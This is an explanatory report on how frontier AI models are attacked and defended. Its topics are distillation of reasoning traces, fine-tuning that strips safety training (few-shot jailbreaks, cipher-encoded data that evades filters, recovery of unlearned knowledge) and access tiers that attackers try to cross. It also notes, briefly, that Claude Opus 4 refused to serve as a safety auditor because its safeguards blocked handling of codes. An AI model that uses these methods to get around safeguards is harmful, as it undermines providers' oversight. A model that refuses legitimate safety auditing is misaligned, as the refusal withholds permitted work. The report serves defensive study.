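Panfilov and colleagues looked for evidence of copying in the models themselves. In an appendix, they compare reasoning traces recovered from Claude Opus with those of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In one example, they gave K3 a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, along with the first sentence of Opus 4.8's trace. K3 continued with the same approach as Opus, treating the photons as free fermions and taking care over the boundary conditions. The two models' visible answers then opened with the same heading and almost the same two sentences.

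This evidence is suggestive but weak. K3 was continuing a sentence that Opus had written, so the example does not show how K3 reasons without that prompt. The approach is also standard for this kind of problem, so any well-trained model might choose it. The similar wording is harder to explain by the physics alone, but K3 could have learned Claude's style from the many Claude answers on public websites. Similar traces also cannot show who collected the training data or whether they broke any rules to get it.

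It is also unclear what legal wrong the campaigns involved. LawAI, a research institute, thinks the attacks, as the companies describe them, are "very unlikely" to support a trade-secret claim under current American law. Distillation often violates a provider's terms of service, but calling every such violation theft would make the term far too broad. LawAI thinks the false identities are the more serious legal question, since getting around access limits could lead to a civil or criminal case under American computer-fraud law.

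Critics reply that the accusers also trained their models on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. The comparison weakens the companies' moral complaint, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or on the concern that a student model can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards.

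### How much hidden reasoning adds

Both sides have put much of their effort into reasoning traces, so it matters how much a student model gains from them. OpenAI studied this for cybersecurity, where a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might learn skills that also help with attacks, even if the teacher never answered a harmful request.

OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's outputs. It trained one on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers can see, and the other on the exact reasoning traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

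Reinforcement learning on both students then narrowed the advantage of the one trained on exact traces. OKDIARIO reports that this student stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result supports this conclusion for an attacker who can use a lot of computation, but it also shows that training on visible outputs alone can produce a competitive student.

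*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a possible explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning improves a model's success on a single attempt more than distillation does, but that distillation more efficiently extends the model's reasoning boundary, meaning the hardest problems it can solve given several attempts.

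A made-up example shows how these can differ. Suppose that one student always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four. A second student solves each of the ten problems on 30 percent of its attempts. On a single attempt, the first student scores 60 percent and the second 30. With ten independent attempts at each problem, the first student still scores 60 percent, while the second solves each problem with probability

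$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

The second student is more useful to someone who plans to continue training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the student sometimes finds, and the second student sometimes finds each of the ten.

The paper explains the difference by what each method rewards. Distillation makes the student's probabilities *q* match the teacher's probabilities *p*, which amounts to reducing the quantity

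$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose the teacher solves a problem by three methods, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the student gives any method a probability near zero, that method's term in the distillation loss becomes very large, so training pushes the student to learn all three. This makes distillation "mode-covering". Reinforcement learning is "mode-seeking", because a student that gets the right answer with one method can abandon the other two without losing reward.

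This roughly fits OpenAI's result, in which the advantage of exact traces remained only at the largest computing budget, although more computation in OpenAI's test does not necessarily mean more separate attempts. Even so, a defence can look effective because the student model scores badly on single attempts, and still leave the attacker with a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

Hiding the traces also doesn't prevent an attacker from making substitutes. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* proposes a method called trace inversion, in which a separate model reads a question, the teacher's answer and any available summary, then writes a detailed trace that could have led to that answer. The student then trains on this invented trace, which can be useful without matching the teacher's real reasoning, as long as its steps are sound. The prompts DeepSeek allegedly used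 had a similar purpose, but the teacher, Claude, was to write the substitute instead of a separate model.

### Detecting and limiting extraction

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The methods cover reuse of reasoning, the content of requests, and networks of accounts.

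The first measure limits what customers can do with encrypted reasoning. According to an Anthropic support page, new API accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers every account. Accounts counted as new from 31 August, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. An attacker with older accounts could therefore avoid the restriction on models where it applies only to new ones. Anthropic also stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning traces, and made Sonnet 5.5's traces readable only for the organisation that made the original request.

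The second measure is a two-stage classifier that detects requests designed to reveal the model's full reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack it, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The company says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate traffic and is about as robust as the classifiers that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent of legitimate requests can still affect many people, and if attacks are rare, a customer it blocks may well be legitimate. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, that 10,000 of them are extraction attempts, and that the classifier catches 95 percent of these. It blocks 9,500 attempts and 9,990 legitimate requests, so more than half of the requests it blocks are legitimate. With ten times as many attempts out of the same 10 million requests,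 it would block 95,000 attempts and 9,900 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in ten blocked requests would be legitimate.

This matters more now that some blocked requests cost money. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block before the model answers, if Anthropic believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1 percent. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for an attacker, but honest customers also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

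The third measure connects signals from different accounts, so accounts that share a payment card or send similar prompts can count as one customer. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of an operation's start, and caps usage by persistent offenders. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Both companies share technical clues with other providers.

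Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. That makes it less likely that the measures are merely for show, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure for the reduction in reasoning tokens extracted on its platform. KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has checked that figure. It probably leaves out any extraction that Anthropic's systems miss, and attackers may have moved to other providers, which it doesn't cover. The figure is also little evidence about student models that learn from ordinary answers.

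### A limit on watching queries

Real extraction campaigns have been detectable partly because they were repetitive. Theoretical work suggests that a more careful attacker could make extraction look like normal use. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer showed that someone can learn some simple kinds of unknown function by querying them, while hiding what they are learning from an observer who reads every query and answer. Their result assumes that a well-known mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

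That problem is learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits. Each clue consists of a random selection of positions in the string and whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If every clue is true, ordinary algebra recovers the secret from about as many clues as there are bits. If some of the clues are randomly false, no one knows an efficient method for long strings, and the clues look like random data to anyone without the secret. A covert learner uses this to choose queries that look random to an observer but have a hidden relationship, which the learner knows and can use to combine the answers.

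Karchmer applied the idea to model theft in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence looks at a customer's queries and decides whether to keep answering. It is complete if it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound if it stops anyone extracting the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient observational defence can be both for decision trees of moderate size. The attacker's queries look like those of an honest customer, so a defence that stops the attacker must also stop honest customers.

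The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Learning parity with noise must be hard even for an attacker with a great deal of computing time. The proof uses a stronger version of the usual assumption.
- The defence must run in a reasonable amount of time and judge customers only by their queries. Payment records, network addresses and identity checks are outside the theorem.
- Honest queries must follow a distribution that the attacker can imitate. In the basic case they are random strings of bits, which are much easier to imitate than the work of a real software company.
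- The model must be a fairly small decision tree. A language model is far more complicated, and the theorem does not supply a way to extract one.

The result rules out a general guarantee that monitoring queries will always expose extraction, because such a guarantee would have to cover the simple models too. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring must fail. Providers can still use evidence about accounts, which the theorem doesn't cover. This helps explain why false identities and proxy networks matter so much to attackers. Capping the total number of queries can also help, since the theorem allows the attacker many queries and a covert attack may need more than an open one.

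### Answers that teach less

A provider can also change the outputs so that a student learns less from them, which doesn't require identifying the attacker. One approach uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would help a real student most, then makes the teacher less likely to choose them. Another rewrites the reasoning so that it still makes sense to a reader but is worse training data. Watermarking instead leaves a statistical pattern in the outputs that a student may inherit, so that the provider can show later where the training data came from. If the test for the pattern sometimes gives false alarms, the copier can claim that the match is a coincidence.

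Changes to the outputs also affect honest customers, who receive the same text. Some methods have reduced the teacher's accuracy considerably. *The Distillation Game* proposes a method that needs less computation, based on a product of experts. As the teacher writes, the service multiplies the probabilities that the teacher and a stand-in student give each token. Suppose the teacher gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the stand-in gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling the service chooses B about 86 percent of the time. A student similar to the stand-in already gives B a high probability, so it learns less from seeing it. The drawback is that the service usually outputs B even though the teacher gave A the higher probability.

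The same paper shows that earlier tests overstated the strength of such defences. In those tests, the student trained passively on whatever the defended teacher produced, but a real attacker can adapt, for example by giving more weight to the most useful examples. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than passive students did. The advantage of the more computationally demanding defences over the product of experts shrank considerably.

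These methods are easiest to justify for reasoning traces, because many customers never read the traces. But the largest providers already hide their traces, which leaves the answers as the main training data. Making an answer less useful for training a student model may also make it less useful to a customer who wants to learn from it, check it or build on it.

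## Fine-tuning as permission to change the model

Queries leave the model's weights unchanged, but a fine-tuning job changes them based on examples the customer supplies. Providers rely heavily on the model itself to withhold dangerous abilities. It is trained to refuse certain requests, and this refusal behavior depends on the same weights as its other skills. A customer who can retrain the model can therefore change the mechanism that enforces the provider's rule. The closest equivalent on a hardware security module (HSM) would be a command that let any caller rewrite the device's software.

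The damage doesn't spread to other customers' models, because each job produces a separate model or adapter. But the tuned model keeps the base model's abilities. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argued in a 2024 policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open-weight one. The main remaining difference is that the provider still runs the tuned model, so it can test the model before release, monitor its answers and delete it.

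### The pipeline and its checks

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. In the guide's sample output, a job that trained on 1,700 tokens finished in about 15 minutes. The provider can check something at every stage, but each check has a blind spot:

| Stage | What the provider can check | What the check can miss |
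|---|---|---|
| Upload | The customer's identity and history; the size and format of the file | What the examples will do to the model |
| Screening | Whether individual examples contain harmful text, and how many do | Harm that no single example contains |
| Training | The settings; the effect of each step on the provider's own test questions | Behaviour those questions don't cover |
| Evaluation | Whether the tuned model answers harmful requests | Behaviour that appears only with unusual inputs |
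| Serving | Each request and answer; the model's internal activity; patterns across accounts | Harm that isn't visible in a single exchange |

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The listed categories don't include hacking or weapons design, which are among the abilities providers most want to withhold.

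A rejected customer learns which categories failed, pays nothing and may try again. This helps someone who made a mistake, but it also lets others use the check as an oracle to find its limits. Microsoft stores only the verdict from each evaluation, without the training data. This protects customers' privacy but probably makes it harder to notice several accounts submitting variations of one rejected file.

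The provider has to evaluate intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three, which customers can query like any finished model. If the provider tested only the final version, an unsafe checkpoint could reach the customer.

A job can also start from a model that an earlier job produced. If the provider compares each model only with the one it started from, a series of small changes could pass every check and still add up to a large one. The provider can avoid this by comparing every tuned model with the original base model.

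Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the screener less to read, because the data need not contain any sample answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or model that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the service generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model towards those with higher scores. Because the grader defines the desired behaviour, a provider has to review it as well as the prompts.

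### The early findings

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. By October, Qi and colleagues had shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, could break its safeguards. The tuned model answered a wide range of harmful requests, including for bomb-making instructions and malware, although the researchers had trained it on neither. Stanford HAI's brief on this work also describes a version that used 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful but made the model more responsive to users. OpenAI's moderation tools did not flag these examples.

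Zhan and colleagues repeated the result on GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, is one of the methods that teach a model to refuse.) They used 340 examples, which a weaker model could generate, and reported a 95 percent success rate. Pelrine and colleagues removed core safeguards from GPT-4 with either 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones. The three teams used different models and tests, so their example counts don't show which method was most efficient.

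The problem persisted in later models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced eight published attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All eight got past the existing defences, and they confirmed that the tuned models gave harmful answers.

### Why a few examples are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*: safety training had mostly taught the models they studied how to begin a reply. They compared models trained to refuse with the versions from before that training, and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens of a reply. When they forced an earlier version to begin with a few words of refusal, it usually went on to refuse.

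Suppose a model opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 99 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent it opens helpfully, and then gives a full answer nine times in ten. It complies with 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.9 percent, of harmful requests. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a helpful opening to 95 percent and changes nothing else, the model complies with about 86 percent of them, using an ability to answer that it had before fine-tuning.

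The usual training loss also puts nearly all of the pressure to change on the few opening tokens that keep the safeguard in place. On an example that contains the full answer, the helpful opening contributes a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, while everything after it contributes −ln 0.9, or about 0.1.

Harmless data can have a similar effect by accident. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces the customer's examples, not whether it still refuses harmful requests. If every example shows a prompt followed immediately by a helpful reply, the model may become more likely to start all its replies that way. Li and colleagues found that purely benign examples could weaken the safeguards of models trained to follow instructions. In one of Egler and colleagues' benign test cases, a model fine-tuned to learn Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were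 not very coherent or useful.

A weakened model is therefore poor evidence that its owner meant harm. The provider still has reason to block the model, but closing the account every time would punish customers who only wanted a better translation model.

### Refusals and suppressed abilities

Removing a refusal exposes an ability that the model never lost. For a stronger guarantee, developers have tried unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model bad at a subject, such as dangerous virology, even when it doesn't refuse. A customer has to teach the knowledge again from scratch if unlearning erased it, but a little fine-tuning may bring it back if unlearning only suppressed it.

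*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment to tell these apart. The researchers applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrained the models on some of them and tested them on the rest. Since the retraining data did not contain the remaining facts, any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. The models regained 88 percent of their accuracy from before unlearning. At that rate, a model that had originally answered 80 percent of the questions correctly would return to about 70 percent.

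In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used even less data against RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous abilities.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the data for several models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so filtering doesn't help against a customer who already has the relevant documents.

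These experiments used research models whose weights the experimenters held. A customer of a commercial API has less control over training and must pass the provider's checks, so the figures don't predict success rates there. The experiments do suggest that when customers can tune a model, the provider should treat abilities the model refuses to use or was trained to forget as still present. The risk is much lower for an ability the base model never had, because the customer would have to supply the missing knowledge in the training file, where the provider can look for it.

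### Screening, safety data and limits on training

Screening catches crude attempts, but it also blocks some legitimate fine-tuning jobs. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file for containing too many examples that broke its policies. The developer had run the file through OpenAI's own moderation model with a very strict threshold, and it flagged nothing. In another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer says that a model for planning data analysis failed the safety evaluation after training, although the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Both accounts are unverified, but a check that blocks legitimate work without a clear explanation is a real problem for customers.

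*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute) concludes that checking training examples and model outputs one at a time is fundamentally limited as a way to prevent misuse.

A provider can also mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data, so that the model is trained to refuse harmful requests while it learns the new task. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this helped but did not fully restore the original safeguards. Wang and colleagues strengthened the idea in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024). The provider attaches a secret phrase to its safety examples during training, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with refusing harmful requests, then silently adds it to every request once the model is in use. As few as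 11 such examples restored attacked models to roughly their original level of safety. The method depends on the phrase staying secret and on the customer's data not outweighing the provider's, so it is probably better suited to preventing accidental damage than to stopping a determined attacker.

The provider can also restrict the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that settings that change the model more at each step tended to do more harm to its safeguards. An upper limit on step size would reduce this harm. Google imposed a lower limit after Labunets and colleagues showed that the loss from jobs with tiny steps could reveal log probabilities. A fine-tuning service may therefore need both limits.

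If refusals depend on the first few tokens, the provider can protect those tokens directly. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective to penalise large shifts in the model's early tokens while leaving later ones freer to change. This made the safeguards more durable under the fine-tuning attacks they tried, with little drop in performance on ordinary tasks. The method requires the provider to control the objective, so it cannot be used with interfaces that let customers write their own loss function.

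None of these measures covers every kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model.

### Reading the model's activations

Some attacks evade content filters by putting harmful material in a code. The tuned model learns to read and write the code, but to a filter the encoded text looks like meaningless characters or innocent prose. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test defences against these attacks. They tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on various ordinary tasks and on seven codes.

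Their own defence was a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. The probe converts the activations at the request's last token into a score between 0 and 1, using weights fitted to labelled examples. The provider blocks or reviews a request if its score is above a threshold. The probe can work on coded text because the tuned model has to interpret the text to answer it, and the activations reflect the text's meaning.

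The researchers compared the probe with three other monitors. Every coded test item was harmful, so the accuracy on these items is also the detection rate:

| Monitor | Average detection over seven codes | Weakest code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.03% | 0% |
| A separate Claude model, told to watch for codes | 89.5% | 45.8% |
| The tuned model, asked to check its own input | 96.4% | 87.4% |
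| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% |

The probe's training data included four of the codes. The 96.8 percent figure is for a code outside that data but related to codes in it. The probe also caught 99.5 percent of requests in a code from a family not represented in the training data. On models tuned for ordinary tasks, it classified at least 99.6 percent of prompts correctly, counting harmless and harmful prompts together. The paper describes the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, only as "low to moderate".

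These are strong results, but the researchers did not test attackers who train the model specifically to fool the probe. This gap is important because the customer can change the activations that the probe reads. The probe also did poorly on unfamiliar codes when its training examples were all in plain text. It improved sharply once the researchers added a single family of codes, but a provider may not have an example of the next attack to train on.

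Youstra and colleagues also found at least 100 independent patterns in the activations that could each distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They concluded that any single probe might miss harm that shows up in other patterns. A defender could instead run several probes based on different patterns, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all.

### Auditing the tuned model

Egler and colleagues took a broader approach by having an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job before release. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, query the original and tuned models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and write code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

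A standard safety test often misses the problem because the tuned model misbehaves only when a request has a particular form. The agent can look for that form in the training data and then try it on the model. In one case, it worked out a code from three examples, sent the tuned model a harmful question in that code and decoded the answer. The original model failed to decode the same question.

The researchers tested eight malicious models and five benign ones, with 20 separate audits of each. A provider chooses the score at which to block a job, and a lower cut-off catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers:

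| What the agent could use | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful-request benchmark alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data alone | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a benchmark it could adapt to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
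| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result, with every tool available, is 56.2 percent detection at a 1 percent false positive rate. Each of the eight attacks was caught at least some of the time. But detection at that false positive rate varied erratically as tools were added, falling from 47.7 to 4.2 percent with the summary and then rising to 56.2 percent with code. Each row of the table has only 100 audits of benign models, so 1 percent is a single false alarm, and one or two unusual audits can change the result completely. One false alarm in 100 is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.03 to 5 percent. That range understates the uncertainty, because the 100 audits covered only five different models.

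The value of such a detector also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 50 are malicious. At the headline rates, the auditor flags 28 of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

$$\frac{0.562 \times 50}{0.562 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 9{,}950} = \frac{28.1}{28.1 + 99.5} \approx 0.22$$

At the headline rates, nearly four in five flagged customers are honest, and the auditor misses 22 malicious models. A person could review the 128 flagged jobs, so the auditor would be useful for deciding where to look, but it would be a poor basis for banning customers automatically. If the true false-positive rate is 5 percent, the auditor flags almost 500 honest jobs, and only about one flagged job in 19 is malicious.

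Attackers may also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 56.2 percent chance of detection, at least one of three attempts would escape detection about 82 percent of the time. Closing an account after a confirmed detection helps if the attacker cannot easily open another.

Repeated audits can help the defender. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten separate audits of the same fine-tuning job, using only the training data and the two models. The detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6 to 49.4 percent, but this required at least ten times as many audits.

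Some false alarms were reasonable because benign fine-tuning had weakened the model. Others may be hard to avoid because a strong enough auditor can get a harmful answer even from a safe model. An attacker might also target the agent by adding text to a training file to confuse it or convince it that the data is safe, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed. The researchers could not use Anthropic's stronger Opus 4 as the auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to handle codes and material about dangerous weapons.

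### Safeguards that the customer cannot retrain

Filtering requests and answers with a separate model is the most direct repair for the fault in fine-tuning, because the filter keeps working however much the customer changes the main model. But the filter may fail to interpret the text it checks. In Youstra and colleagues' test, a separate Claude model that the attacker had not altered still missed more than half of the harmful requests written in one code.

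Combining defences helps, though probably less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. An audit that misses 44 percent of malicious models and a filter that misses 10 percent of those models' harmful answers would together let through about 4 percent of the answers if they failed independently. But a code that hides the attack from one defence may well hide it from the other.

Providers can also act against individual users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may block end users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky, using an identifier that developers attach to each request. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced a similar label in November 2026, so that Google can trace a violation to one user of an application instead of penalising the whole project. These identifiers are useful when an honest developer offers a tuned model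 to the public, but they do little if the developer is the attacker, because the developer assigns them.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Fine-tuning is still on sale, but mostly on smaller or older models:

| Provider | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, as of June 2026; existing customers only | o4-mini, as of June 2026 | Screening of training files; safety checks on all tuned models |
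| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally available since 20 November 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as of August 2026 | None mentioned in the reinforcement guide |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, until at least the end of September 2026 | o4-mini, as of April 2026 | Screening of training data; evaluation before deployment |

OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service closes to its remaining customers in January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in its published schedule, so it would be wrong to assume that safety was the cause.

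Google is moving the other way. Besides the new supervised service, it lets customers define their own reward functions and run reinforcement fine-tuning on top of an earlier supervised job, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The guide doesn't mention safety checks, but Google may still run them.

Microsoft said in early 2026 that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It plans to host tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027, more than two months after OpenAI retires its own. When one company stops offering fine-tuning for a model, customers can therefore still tune it through another company that applies different checks. Microsoft (2026) extended training of the reasoning model o4-mini to more than 13 regions in April. An unofficial copy of Microsoft's blog lists reinforcement fine-tuning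 for GPT-5 from May, with restricted access.

Google's November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon describe the models' functions at length but don't mention fine-tuning. Keeping the strongest models out of the fine-tuning service limits what attackers can gain, because a weaker base model has fewer dangerous abilities for them to unlock. That protection will shrink if providers open more capable models to fine-tuning before improving their checks.

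## Access tiers and harm assembled from permitted requests

Keeping the strongest models out of a fine-tuning service restricts every customer equally, but some have a good reason to want the abilities that providers hold back. A company that runs a power grid, for example, may need to write a working exploit to learn whether a flaw in its software is dangerous. Providers therefore sort customers into access tiers, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both made such tiers central to their most powerful releases.

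An attacker can defeat access tiers by gaining a more trusted customer's privileges, or by staying in the lowest tier and assembling a forbidden result from requests that tier allows. Identity checks help against impostors but do much less against someone who makes only permitted requests.

### One model, several sets of powers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same model, and only the safeguards differ. Fable has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos customers get the model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

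Anthropic also planned a programme that would give biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. The tiers therefore can't be ranked from least to most access, because a cyber defender and a biologist each have a capability that the other lacks. If they shared their accounts, they would have both.

The September releases kept the same arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. TechSpot describes Mythos 5.1 as a version of the same model.

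Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, a jailbreak that got past all of Fable's classifiers would give a member of the public roughly what a Mythos customer has. Anthropic calls a method that does this reliably a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

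Switching to Opus 4.8 serves honest users better than a refusal because they still get an answer. Anthropic tells users whenever the switch happens, and an attacker can use this feedback to find the classifier's limits, as with rejected fine-tuning files.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned at launch to give the advanced functions to a few testers before widening access. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

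Astra completes more security work under the Blue tier of the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when asked to write exploits that demonstrate flaws, the model completed 2.4 percent of tasks under standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Some safeguards remained under Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

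By the end of November, Blue approval alone no longer reduced Astra's refusals. OpenAI listed these tiers:

| Models | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
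| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user then has to enable it for the request. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the powers its current job needs.

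OpenAI also has a tier below the standard one, for accounts that it considers higher risk. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for this tier, which rules out most security work with both defensive and offensive uses. An account can move down to this tier without its owner applying.

These arrangements rely on four kinds of enforcement, often in combination:

| What enforces the boundary | Example | What an outsider needs to cross it |
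|---|---|---|
| A separate model | GPT-6 Cyber | An approved account, or a copy of the weights |
| A classifier | Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards | A request that the classifier misjudges |
| An account flag | Reduced refusals under Daybreak | An approved account, or a program that uses one |
| A contract | OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak access | An approved customer who is willing to break it |

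A separate model restricts access only to abilities that the public model lacks. For those abilities, it seems to be the strongest boundary, because no prompt can change one model's weights into another's. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes GPT-5.6 Cyber as a model made specifically for cybersecurity, but the general-purpose Astra can write exploits too, as the 92 percent figure shows. Public access to abilities that both models share still depends on refusals and classifiers.

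### Getting into the wrong tier

Someone who wants higher-tier access can apply under a false identity. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security work and how they plan to use the model, and individuals must verify who they are. These checks make false accounts harder to get, but not impossible. The proxy networks that resold Claude replaced banned accounts quickly, though they were buying ordinary access, which is much easier to get than Daybreak approval.

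An attacker who steals an approved account does not have to apply for access. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also send requests from a network address on an approved list, so an outsider who steals only the key cannot use it from an unlisted address.

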